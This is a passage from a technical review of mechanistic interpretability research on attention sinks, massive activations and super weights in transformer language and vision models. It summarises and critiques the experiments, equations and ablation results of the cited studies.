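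Other researchers propose that the constant serves as a reference point. Ruscio and colleagues (2025), in *What Are You Sinking?*, argue that sinks emerge very early in training because they give the model a stable coordinate system, and that the type of position encoding affects which kind of coordinate system it gets. *How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the sink at the first position to a mechanism in the first two layers. The mechanism depends on the causal mask, which makes the first token the only one that can attend only to itself, and not on the meaning of the opening marker. It produces a fixed vector with a very large norm, which the paper describes as a consistent reference point for heads throughout the network. During training, the mechanism first appeared in deeper layers, then spread among the early positions in shallow layers, and finally settled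 in the first two layers.

This is good evidence that the model makes a fixed vector available. It is harder to establish whether heads use that vector as a reference, in any sense beyond attending to it. A head that uses the sink as an off switch also needs a target it can locate reliably, and a long vector in a fixed direction is easy to locate.

Models do not all produce sinks in the same way. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies several components that together produce the sink in that model, including structure in its key matrices and the way it transforms position encodings. Other models lack one or another of these components and still have sinks, so sinks are unlikely to be an accident of any single component, though they could still be a by-product of softmax.

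### Broadcasting, and how to tell it from a no-op

A sink could also collect information about the whole input and pass the same information to all the other tokens. The idea comes from vision transformers, where researchers noticed that a few background patches attracted a lot of attention and seemed to hold information about the entire image. Darcet and colleagues (2024) gave such models a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. The registers absorbed much of the attention, and the models' representations improved.

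Fesser and colleagues worked out what should distinguish a broadcast from a no-op. They began with a bound. Suppose every attending token gives the sink at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention, the head's output is never longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta+\varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon} .$$

Suppose a head puts 98 per cent of its attention on the sink, no value vector is longer than 10, and the head's output is no longer than 0.1. The sink's value vector can then be at most 0.31 long. So if a strongly concentrated head is really off, its sink must have a small value, because the other tokens have too little weight to cancel a large one.

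A broadcast needs a sink value of ordinary size. It also leaves a trace in the output. If all tokens attend almost entirely to one sink, the head adds roughly the same vector to each of them, scaled by its attention weight. Stack these additions as the rows of a matrix and it has a rank of about one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single vector. Fesser and colleagues measure this with the stable rank,

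$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value, a measure of how strongly the matrix extends in its main direction. If all the additions lie along one direction, the stable rank is 1. If they extend equally in two perpendicular directions, it is 2.

To check that the two patterns arise in practice, they trained small models on tasks that call for one or the other. In the no-op task, one head had to reproduce each random input vector, but output zero whenever the vector pointed to a certain side of a hidden direction, so it couldn't stay off permanently. In all the runs they tested, the head used one token as a sink and gave it a value close to zero. It never learned to produce zero by making several values cancel. In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to find a particular source token and add a rotated copy of it to every position.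 One layer learned to attend almost entirely to the source. The source's value vector had a length of about 5.5, the same as other tokens' values, and the stable rank of that layer's output was about one. The attention maps of both tasks have the same bright vertical stripe.

Both patterns also appear in large trained models. In DINOv2-G, a vision transformer from Meta, one group of sinks lies mostly in early and middle layers and has value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens. Another group lies in deeper layers and has value vectors of normal length and outputs of rank about one. In a version of the model with registers, most of the sinks move to the registers without changing what they do. Both groups remain, and most register sinks look like no-ops while a minority look like broadcasts.

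Fesser and colleagues then altered the sinks in trained models and measured how much the final vectors of the image patches changed.

| Change | No-op-like sinks | Broadcast-like sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Substitute the head's average sink value, or one from another image | Little effect | Much less effect than an ordinary value |
| Substitute an ordinary token's value | Large effect | Large effect |
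| Remove attention to the sink | Large effect | Large effect |

The left-hand results are what we would expect if the sink were an off switch. Setting its value to zero does no harm, but forcing the head to attend elsewhere does. Zeroing a broadcast-like sink, however, removes something that later layers use.

The second row is surprising because substituting a value from another image did much less damage than substituting an ordinary value. If a broadcast-like sink carried information about the image, a value from the wrong image should have disrupted the model badly. Fesser and colleagues conclude that the sink's contribution is largely the same for every image, as the bias account predicts. Value length and output rank can show that a sink adds something shared, but not whether it is a constant or information about the image. In the heads tested here, most of it was a constant. The toy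 model did broadcast information about its input, because the task required it, but trained vision models seem to do this less than the noticeboard idea suggests.

The two functions also respond differently to changes in design. When Fesser and colleagues trained vision models with gated attention, no-op-like sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast-like sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. A gate can suppress attention's output without a sink, but it doesn't provide another way to share a vector among all tokens. Adding a pathway that gave every token a shared vector without using attention, along with a penalty that discouraged attention from doing the same, reduced broadcast-like sinks in the gated model to 0.53 per image.

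All these measurements come from vision transformers, which have no causal mask. In a language model, the first token can't attend to anything after it, so if it broadcasts anything, it must broadcast the same thing whatever text follows. A full stop in the middle of a text is a better candidate for broadcasting information about the text, because it may hold a summary of its sentence.

Some indirect evidence suggests that certain sinks in language models do more than act as no-ops. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier meant to detect a model's false statements from the attention that the model's sinks receive. The classifier's only input is attention weights, yet it relies mostly on sinks with long value vectors. If all sinks were no-ops, few would have long value vectors. This doesn't show what the long vectors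 contain or whether their contents are related to the false statements.

### Catch, tag, release

Zhang and colleagues think that the bias and no-op accounts may both be right about the first token but don't explain the later sinks. A head needs only one token to switch itself off, yet it has several sinks, at places that vary with the text. The researchers propose that later sinks mark groups of tokens. The tokens after a sink attend to it, and the head adds the sink's value to each of them as a tag. The tagged tokens continue along the residual stream, where a later layer can pick out everything with the same tag.

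They illustrate this with a two-layer model that has to average the numbers after a separator. For the sequence 5, 1, separator, 2, 4, the answer is 3. Each number $x$ starts as the vector $(x,-1)$, where the second coordinate is reserved for a tag. The separator starts as $(0,-s)$, where $s$ is large, such as 100.

In the first layer, the score between two tokens is the product of their first coordinates plus the product of their second. The token 4 scores 100 with the separator and at most 21 with any number, so it gives the separator practically all its attention. The token 2 does the same. The separator's value is $(0,100)$, and adding it turns the two tokens into $(2,99)$ and $(4,99)$. The tokens 5 and 1 come before the separator, so they can attend only to numbers, whose values are $(0,1)$, and they end up with a tag of 0. The separator attends to itself and also ends up with a tag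 of 0. In the second layer, the last token scores tokens by their tags. It gives 2 and 4 equal weight and everything else almost none, so the average is 3.

The first version of the paper, from February 2025, says that averaging tasks "necessitate" this mechanism. Its theorem proves only that a model with a particular set of weights computes the average, so catching and tagging is one way to do the task. Ran-Milo's theorem, by contrast, holds for every sufficiently accurate model of the kind it covers. Zhang, Khan and Papyan's September 2025 revision, *Attention Sinks*, makes the more modest claim that the mechanism can solve a minimal problem and emerges when a model is trained on that problem.

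Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence in a real language model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. In the prompt they examined, one head in layer 3 had two sinks. They reduced the head's outputs to their main directions of variation and coloured each token accordingly, and the tokens fell into groups according to the sink they attended to. The same groups appeared in the residual stream at layer 17. But tokens that share a sink also tend to be close together in the text, so their vectors at layer 17 may be similar because they belong to the same passage, whether or not they carry a tag. Even if a tag does survive to layer 17, it has no function unless another part of the model uses it.

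Their pruning experiment comes closer to a causal test. Pruning shrinks a model by setting many of its weights to zero. Two common methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, keep only a sparse set of weights. Zhang and Papyan's method, OATS, also keeps a low-rank part, a compact matrix that captures a few dominant directions. Zhang and colleagues compressed Phi-3 Medium by 50 per cent with each method. In one head they examined in layer 36, OATS preserved a sink that the other two methods lost. Deleting the low-rank parts from the query, key and value matrices of layer 2 removed the sinks there.

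They then tested the compressed models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with zero to five solved examples in the prompt. Without examples, all three did about equally well. The OATS model's lead grew with the number of examples, while the SparseGPT model didn't improve at all. Zhang and colleagues reason that a model needs to keep the examples apart and that tags help it do so. That is plausible, but the low-rank part may well preserve other things that help a model learn from examples. A cleaner test would remove the tags from an otherwise intact model.

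Secondary sinks also complicate the tagging explanation. Tags can distinguish two groups of tokens only if the groups' sinks have different values, but a secondary sink should have nearly the same value as the first token. The tags in the Phi-3 Medium head evidently did differ, so secondary sinks may be a different sort of sink from the ones in that head. They appear where the first token draws the least attention, so they may be standing in for it. That would also explain why a head needs more than one off switch.

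The September revision extends the account to newer models. In reasoning models, more heads show the mechanism, and it explains more of the variation between token vectors. Sinks are just as common in models that normalise queries and keys before comparing them, which limits the size of the scores.

The revision also adds probing experiments, which train a small classifier to predict some property from the tags. Zhang and colleagues report that the tags carry meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true. If so, these sinks are neither no-ops nor constant biases, since a constant can't differ between true and false statements. Safety monitors that ignore sinks might also miss something relevant. But a successful probe shows only that the tags contain the information, not that the model uses it. A full stop can attend to the statement before it, so its residual stream may reflect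 whether the statement is true. Its value may then reflect this too, and every token that attends to the full stop would receive a copy. To test whether the model uses that copy, one could replace the tag from a true statement with one from a false statement and see whether the model's later answers change.

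## Massive activations: a few enormous numbers that the model depends on

Several explanations of attention sinks rely on the first token having a very long vector that hardly changes from text to text. In Llama 2 7B, nearly all of that length comes from two of the vector's 4,096 coordinates, numbers 1415 and 2533. Sun, Chen and colleagues named such values massive activations. Their definition, which they call loose, requires an absolute value above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of all the activations at that depth.

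In one example from Llama 2 7B, the five largest activations were 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157, and the median was 0.2. The first four count as massive. The fifth is nearly 800 times the median and would count under a slightly looser reading of the definition. Massive activations in this model occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

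Other models have massive activations at different tokens. Llama 2 13B has them only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of". In Llama 2 70B they can exceed 15,000. According to *Mind the Spike* (2026), most modern text models have them on every input. The paper also notes that vision-language models built from these text models have them in the same coordinates, and that image patches can produce them too. Unlike outlier dimensions, these coordinates are large for only a few tokens.

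### Setting them to zero, or to their average

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran their zero and mean ablations at the layer where these numbers first appear. Accuracy in the table is averaged over five multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests.

| Change | Llama 2 7B: perplexity on WikiText | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Llama 2 13B: perplexity on WikiText | Llama 2 13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
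| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40 per cent on these tests, so zeroing the massive activations removed all the ability the tests measure. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm.

The last row is why massive activations can be thought of as biases. Across 100 texts, the largest activation in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. Both vary by only 5 or 6 per cent, so replacing them with their averages discards very little information. A typical activation from the top 1 per cent by size averaged −0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so its value depended almost entirely on the text.

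Sun, Chen and colleagues also found that in the third layer, the tokens that carry massive activations contributed nearly the same vector to every other token's attention output, as a bias would. When they trained a small GPT-2 model with explicit biases in its attention heads, massive activations did not form.

Not every model depends this heavily on its massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* set them to zero in a range of models. Performance collapsed in some, including Llama 2 7B, while perplexity rose moderately in Falcon-7B and hardly changed in Falcon-2-11B. The damage tended to be greater in models whose massive activations rise steeply, stay level and then fall steeply across the layers, but there were exceptions, and the paper found no reliable way to predict which models would fail.

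### From first position to massive activation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced how a massive activation forms, mainly in Llama 2 7B. Their account starts with the causal mask, which fixes the first token's attention weight on itself at 1 in every head. The attention block's output for that token therefore reduces to

$$\Big(\sum_{\text{heads}} W_O W_V\Big)\,\tilde h_1 ,$$

a fixed matrix multiplied by the token's normalised vector. For every later token, the output also depends on what came before.

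In the trained model, this fixed matrix turns the first token's vector towards one direction, which triggers the next step. To check that the token's position matters and not its meaning, the researchers tested every vocabulary entry in first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 entries developed massive activations. Across seven models, the share ranged from 98.4 per cent in two Qwen2.5 models to 99.9 per cent in two Qwen3 models, and the same entries rarely developed them in other positions. Most of the entries that did not develop them in first position were rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings were still close to their initial random values, presumably because training had seldom updated them.

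This is strong evidence about position. The test also confirms that the matrix sends almost 32,000 different embeddings close to a single direction, even though a linear map generally sends different inputs to different outputs. It doesn't explain how training produced such a matrix.

Full stops and line breaks reach the same direction because the model processes them much like the first token. Their embeddings nearly line up with the learned scale factors in RMSNorm, so they come out of normalisation unusually large. In many early heads, these tokens then attend mostly to themselves, whatever precedes them, and the same fixed matrix applies. This alone would give every full stop massive activations, but in Llama 2 7B only the first one has them, so something about later full stops must prevent it.

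The large numbers themselves come from a feed-forward block. Take its normalised input $\tilde h$, and fold the scale factors of RMSNorm into the weights, so that $\tilde h$ always has length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The block's output at coordinate $k$ is

$$F(\tilde h)_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot\tilde h)\,(u_i\cdot\tilde h),$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $D$ is $W_{\text{down}}$. For the tokens in question, SiLU in Llama 2 7B leaves its input nearly unchanged. Dropping it gives a quadratic form,

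$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot\tilde h)(u_i\cdot\tilde h) = \tilde h^{\top} S_k\,\tilde h ,$$

with $S_k$ a symmetric matrix built from the weights. At most coordinates $S_k$ is unremarkable. At the coordinates with massive activations, it has one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ far larger than the others, with a unit eigenvector $s$. Keeping only that term leaves

$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta ,$$

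where $\theta$ is the angle between $\tilde h$ and $s$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues print the last expression as $\lambda_k\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which seems to be a slip, since the line before it has the square.

Squaring the cosine widens the gap between aligned and unrelated tokens. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, $\cos^2\theta$ averages 1/4,096, so an unrelated token gets an output of about $\lambda_k$. A perfectly aligned token gets $4{,}096\,\lambda_k$, so an eigenvalue of about 0.62 would be enough to produce 2,557. Without the square, a perfectly aligned token's output would be only about 64 times that of an unrelated token.

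The direction $s$ is nearly the same for all the affected coordinates, so they become massive together, in proportions set by their eigenvalues. The values from Llama 2 7B fit this well. If 2,622 and 1,547 belong to one token and 802 and 477 to another, the two pairs should have nearly the same ratio, and their ratios are 1.69 and 1.68.

The numbers persist in the residual stream because later blocks only add to it, and they typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller at these coordinates. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, the massive activations are written by block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer. Block 62 writes almost the same numbers with the opposite sign, which cancels them before the model makes its prediction. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 writes the numbers and blocks 70 and 72 remove them. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language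 Models* gives a related description, in which a direction computed from a layer's weights predicts the sudden growth and negative eigenvalues explain the sudden decay.

### What normalisation does to the first token

No block takes the number 2,557 as input, because RMSNorm comes first. Suppose the first token's vector has entries of 2,557 and −1,507, and the other 4,094 entries have a size of about 0.2. The quantity that RMSNorm divides by is

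$$\sqrt{\frac{2{,}557^2 + 1{,}507^2 + 4{,}094\times 0.2^2}{4{,}096}} \approx 46.4 .$$

Ignoring the learned scale factors, normalisation turns the two large entries into about 55 and −32, and the others into 0.0043. In an ordinary token whose entries all have a size of 0.2, the divisor is also 0.2, so every entry ends up with a size of 1. The first token's ordinary content is therefore about 230 times smaller than another token's after normalisation, and later blocks receive hardly any information from that position about what the first word was.

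What they receive instead is nearly constant. Any two tokens with massive activations have them in the same coordinates and in the same proportions, so their normalised vectors are almost identical, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed by comparing directions. A head's key for such a token is then roughly

$$k \approx 55\,W_K e_{a} - 32\,W_K e_{b},$$

where $W_K e_a$ and $W_K e_b$ are the columns of the key matrix for the two coordinates. This is the same key in every text. A head whose queries generally point towards it has a sink, and a head whose queries lie closer to ordinary keys doesn't.

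This calculation also suggests another way to interpret the zeroing experiment. Setting the massive activations to zero removes a constant, but it also lets the first token's remaining content through normalisation at full strength, about 230 times larger than anything the later blocks received from that position in training. The collapse may therefore be partly due to spoofing. It shows that the finished model has adapted to massive activations, but it doesn't show that a model needs them to predict text well.

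### A whole direction or a single channel

Mao, Chen and colleagues challenged part of this account in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October 2026). The quadratic formula above depends on SiLU leaving its input nearly unchanged. They tested this assumption in six models by comparing the block's intermediate vector before and after SiLU. The cosine similarity between the two vectors, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.97 in Llama 2 7B, 0.30 in QwQ-32B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They judged that only Llama 2 7B came close to meeting the assumption.

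Mao and colleagues propose that one coordinate of the feed-forward block's input controls whether the block produces massive activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, it is coordinate 894. When the input was five random tokens, the first token had a value of 8.8 at that coordinate and less than 2 in absolute value at every other. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 at coordinate 894. Mao and colleagues then fed the block random vectors that didn't correspond to any text. The output had massive activations when they moved a vector's largest entry to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to either of two other coordinates.

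The formula they derive is still quadratic. Let the input be $x$ at coordinate $c$, with everything else held fixed. As $x$ grows, SiLU passes the intermediate entries that grow in the positive direction and blocks those that grow in the negative direction. Both factors in the product are proportional to $x$, so

$$F(\tilde h) \approx x^2 \sum_{j:\,G_{jc}>0} G_{jc}\,U_{jc}\,D_{:,j},$$

where $G$ and $U$ are $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $D_{:,j}$ is the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$. In Llama 3.2 1B, one column accounts for over 99.9 per cent of the squared weight in this sum, and that column has nearly all its size in a few coordinates. In the other five models, two or three similar columns share the work.

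The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The similarity scores cover the whole intermediate vector, which has thousands of entries, but only a few of those entries write the massive activations. If those few entries are large and positive, SiLU barely changes them: $\mathrm{SiLU}(8)$ is 7.997. A low score can mean that the vector has many large negative entries, which SiLU removes. And a trigger direction that lies almost along one coordinate axis is the same as a controlling channel. Mao and colleagues improve on the earlier formula in one respect, by keeping SiLU. The square in the earlier formula would give $\tilde h$ and $-\tilde h$ the same output, but SiLU doesn't, which explains why the controlling channel must be large and positive in some models and large and negative in others.

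"Controlled by a single channel" is too strong, judging by Mao and colleagues' own test on natural sentences. They overwrote coordinate 894 for the first token in Llama 3.2 1B and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. With the coordinate at its usual value of 8.8, the token received 89 per cent of the attention. That share stayed about the same at every setting down to −2.5, including the range where ordinary tokens lie, and fell to 46 per cent only at −7.5 and below. A strongly negative value can therefore weaken the sink, but the sink doesn't need a large positive value. Either other channels can also trigger massive activations, or the sink can survive without them. Mao and colleagues also say they can't explain why training selects a particular channel.

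*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger role to the normalisation step just before the feed-forward block. In Qwen3-4B, massive activations appear at layer 7, where the learned scale factors of RMSNorm enlarge the first token's vector much more than the others because its content is concentrated in the coordinates with the largest factors. The feed-forward block then multiplies it several hundredfold. Shi and colleagues examined the two parts separately and found that the feed-forward block is the main source of the massive activations, while the scale factors regulate their size. Qwen3-4B has no opening marker, so its first token differs from text to text, but after layer 7 its vector points in nearly the same direction for every input.

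Massive activations come largely from a single layer in Qwen3-4B and Llama 2 7B, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found two blocks that produce them in Qwen2.5 7B, in neighbouring layers.

Shi and colleagues regard the fixed direction as a handicap, because attention can't adapt it to the text. Without retraining the model, they masked some of the coordinates that have the largest scale factors in the input to attention. Scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. The gains are small, but they suggest that the trained model can work with a weaker constant than the one it has.

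### Why the first token stands out

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, begin their explanation one step earlier, with the averaging that attention performs. Averaging $n$ independent vectors with equal weights divides their variance by $n$. If the tenth token equally averaged the ten values available to it, the result would have about a third of the spread of a single value. The first token has only its own value, so its vector keeps its full spread. Using random tokens in Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues found that the variation dropped sharply after the first position.

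Two interventions support the idea. In one, the researchers blocked a token at position 10 from attending to anything before it, so its attention output, like the first token's, was not an average over several tokens. The token became a sink. In the other, they left attention alone and enlarged the difference between that token's attention output and the average output, which also made it a sink. Making the output longer did not create a sink on its own. The blocking experiment fits Sun, Canziani and colleagues' account equally well, since a token that can attend only to itself also passes through the fixed matrix.

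However, variance can't be the immediate trigger, because it is a property of many inputs and a feed-forward block processes one vector at a time. An opening marker has the same vector in every text, so its variance across texts is zero, yet it still develops massive activations. The block can respond to how far a vector lies from the average and in which direction. Li and colleagues' second intervention changes this distance. On this reading, their account explains why the first token is so far from the others, and the trigger direction explains why this distance leads to massive activations.

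The idea also accounts for repeated tokens. Averaging identical vectors doesn't shrink them, so a token in a long run of repeats resembles the first token. Li and colleagues cite evidence that such tokens develop massive activations too. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that the sink at the first token disappears from Llama models when the text is one token repeated.

### Super weights

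Researchers can trace the causes down to individual weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one of the roughly 6.7 billion weights in the original Llama 7B to zero. The model's perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70 to 35 per cent. When they instead removed 7,000 other outlier weights, some larger than that one, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

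Yu and colleagues call it a super weight. Every one they found was in $W_{\text{down}}$, the last matrix of a feed-forward block, usually in an early layer, and no model had more than six. Further training to follow instructions did not change their locations. To find candidates, Yu and colleagues looked for a feed-forward block with one extreme value in the input to $W_{\text{down}}$ and another in its output, then took the weight that connects the two.

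For Llama 2 7B, this method identifies the second-layer weight that connects intermediate entry 7890 to coordinate 2533. Li and colleagues analyzed the sizes of the weights and found that the first token strongly activates intermediate entry 7890, which writes mainly to coordinate 2533. Column 7890 is one of the two that dominate Mao and colleagues' formula for this model, and coordinate 2533 is one of the two in which Sun, Chen and colleagues first saw massive activations. The results of these four teams agree even though their methods differ, so the location and the last step of the mechanism are about as well established as anything in this field.

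It is less clear how removing a single weight does so much damage. Doing so in Llama 7B reduced the massive activation by 75 per cent. Yu and colleagues then restored the activation to its normal value while leaving the weight at zero. Accuracy rose to about 50 per cent, recovering roughly 42 per cent of the loss, but perplexity on WikiText was still 721. The weight affects its coordinate at every token, not just the first, so some of the damage probably comes from the other tokens.

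Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0 per cent. Across 500 prompts, removing the weight generally moved probability from meaningful words to common words and punctuation. Yu and colleagues describe the super weight as suppressing common words, but almost any severe damage to how the model processes context could produce the same shift, by leaving it to rely on word frequency.

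A July 2026 retest, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, found that removing the largest weights from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it had no effect. It concludes that weight size alone does not identify super weights. Yu and colleagues had already made this point about Llama 7B, where the super weight isn't the largest. The result doesn't rule out super weights in these models. Mao and colleagues found that three columns jointly produce the massive activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which may be why it is robust, since losing one weight may leave enough of the mechanism intact. Mixture-of-experts models show a similar concentration. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that open models of this kind commonly have a few pivotal experts, such as the three in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

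### Do massive activations organise the middle layers?

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious proposal, in which massive activations play a role in the whole network. It connects them to an earlier observation that representations become compressed in the middle layers. Compression can be measured by stacking the tokens' vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$ and computing how much of the matrix's total squared size lies along a single direction. If nearly all of it lies along that direction, the representation has low entropy and counts as compressed.

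One enormous row is enough to bring this about. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the total squared length of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the largest singular value of $X$ satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R ,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. The proof is short. The square of the largest singular value is the greatest squared size that $X$ has along any one direction, and along the first token's direction it is exactly $M+\alpha R$. With the numbers from the RMSNorm example, $M$ is about 8.8 million. A thousand ordinary tokens contribute about 164 each, so $R$ is about 164,000. Even if none of them line up with the first token, a single direction accounts for at least 98 per cent of the total.

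In six models with between 410 million and 8 billion weights, the first token's vector grew, entropy fell and sinks appeared, all at about the same depth. In two Pythia models, all three emerged together after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. To test the connection, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues left out what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the opening marker in Llama 3 8B, and the massive activation did not form. Entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink fell from over 85 per cent to zero.

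They use this to develop a theory of three phases. In roughly the first fifth of the network, tokens exchange information freely. Massive activations then appear, sinks limit further mixing, and the model works on compressed representations until about 85 per cent of the way through. In the last layers, the other tokens' vectors grow until the first token's vector no longer dominates, and heads attend to particular nearby positions to determine the next word. The theory would explain why classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors work best on the middle layers, while the model's own predictions keep improving until the last layer.

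The theorem is correct, but it supports less of this than the word "compression" suggests. It concerns a matrix that includes the first token, and if that row is removed, the remaining thousand can be as varied as before. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues themselves report that $\alpha R$ stays small compared with $M$, so the low entropy comes from the length of one vector and not from the others aligning with it. That length also doesn't compress the other tokens when they enter a block, because RMSNorm normalizes each token separately. Massive activations could still affect the other tokens through sinks, by limiting how much the tokens mix, but that is Barbero and colleagues' explanation and doesn't require compression.

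The task results show only that good classification and massive activations occur at similar depths. Connecting them would require removing the massive activations and checking whether the middle layers lost their advantage. The phases also vary a good deal. In Llama 3 8B, massive activations arise in the first layer, which leaves little room for an initial phase of mixing.

### Why training produces them

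Massive activations might also help during training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues with the idea that large values weaken the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights. This is plausible because a gradient passing back through RMSNorm shrinks in proportion to the number RMSNorm divides by. In the example above, the first token's gradients would be about 230 times weaker than an ordinary token's. Every later token that attends to a sink sends gradients back to it, so some damping could keep training stable.

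In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) suggest a different benefit, which is that massive activations move a model's internal vectors away from boundaries where its behaviour changes abruptly, so that small disturbances to the input matter less. As language models trained, massive activations grew in step with accuracy on deliberately disturbed embeddings. But many things improve together during training, so an intervention is needed to test whether massive activations cause the improvement.

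Massive activations also persisted under a changed design, which may be a sign that they serve a function. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), small models with a separate, protected channel for their answers developed the massive activation again inside that channel. But the same thing would happen if ordinary training pushed any such channel towards large values for no benefit.

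Researchers disagree even about what conditions make massive activations grow. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* attributes their growth to weight decay. But when Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model both ways, its largest activation reached 3,818 with weight decay and 12,275 without it.

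## Whether sinks and massive activations need each other

In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear to cause attention sinks by giving the first token a nearly constant key that attention heads' queries can match. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the massive activation from forming in Llama 3 8B, the sinks disappeared. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes the view that massive activations cause sinks as the prevailing one.

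Such experiments alter a finished model, whose other parts have adapted to massive activations. Zeroing these activations in Llama 2 7B showed that this trained model fails without them, but not that every good model needs them. A single model that predicts text equally well without them would refute that broader claim, but somebody has to train it from scratch.

### Sinks without massive activations

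Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained the standard version of their Llama-style 7-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens. Three of the changes they then tested concern normalisation. The first, sandwich normalisation, applies an extra RMSNorm to each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. With 4,096 coordinates, RMSNorm limits every entry to 64 times its learned scale factor, so a single block can't easily add a value in the thousands. The second keeps this extra output normalisation but, on the input side, normalises only the queries and keys. The third replaces RMSNorm with DynamicTanh, which applies $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$ to each coordinate separately, so a large value in one coordinate can't shrink the others.

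| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra output normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra output normalisation, normalised queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The third model has no massive activations by the usual threshold of 100, but it still has nearly as many sinks as the baseline and predicts text just as well. The DynamicTanh model has even more sinks, and its heads still use the first token as a stable reference point. So sinks can form without massive activations, and a model of this size can predict text well without them.

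The feed-forward amplifier isn't essential either. When the researchers replaced every feed-forward block with another attention layer, the sink ratio rose to 73.9 per cent and the largest activation was still 637. In this model, large values built up gradually over several layers. Its perplexity rose to 10.8, so it was somewhat worse.

### Massive activations without sinks

Massive activations can also occur when there are few sinks. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues excluded the first 1,024 positions of each text from the training loss and trained on texts of up to 5,120 tokens, the sink ratio fell to 8.0 per cent while the largest activation rose to 42,365. Perplexity stayed at 10.1.

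They conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby text. A head with a sink can leave its spare attention on the first token instead of spreading it over distant words, and this helps less in a model that always has a long context. One reservation is that Gu and colleagues' original sink ratio uses texts of 64 tokens, which would cover only positions where these models never had to predict anything.

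Sinks also depend on the head dimension, the length of each head's query and key vectors. Reducing it from 128 to 8 cut the sink ratio from 46.0 to 4.1 per cent and the largest activation to 291, but perplexity rose to 11.3. Smaller heads reduce the model's total attention capacity, so the researchers also tried holding that total constant by adjusting the number of heads. With 512 heads of dimension 8, the sink ratio was 11.0 per cent and perplexity was 10.7. With 16 heads of dimension 256, the sink ratio was 52.1 per cent and perplexity was 10.1.

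Their explanation is that a larger space makes it easier to keep the sink's key apart from ordinary keys. As a rough calculation, suppose every entry of a query and the sink's matching key has size 1. Their score is then the square root of the dimension, which is 2.8 for dimension 8 and 11.3 for dimension 128. If 999 other tokens each had a score of 0, the sink would get under 2 per cent of the attention at dimension 8 and about 99 per cent at dimension 128. Real entries can be larger than 1, so a strong sink is harder to form in a small head but not impossible.

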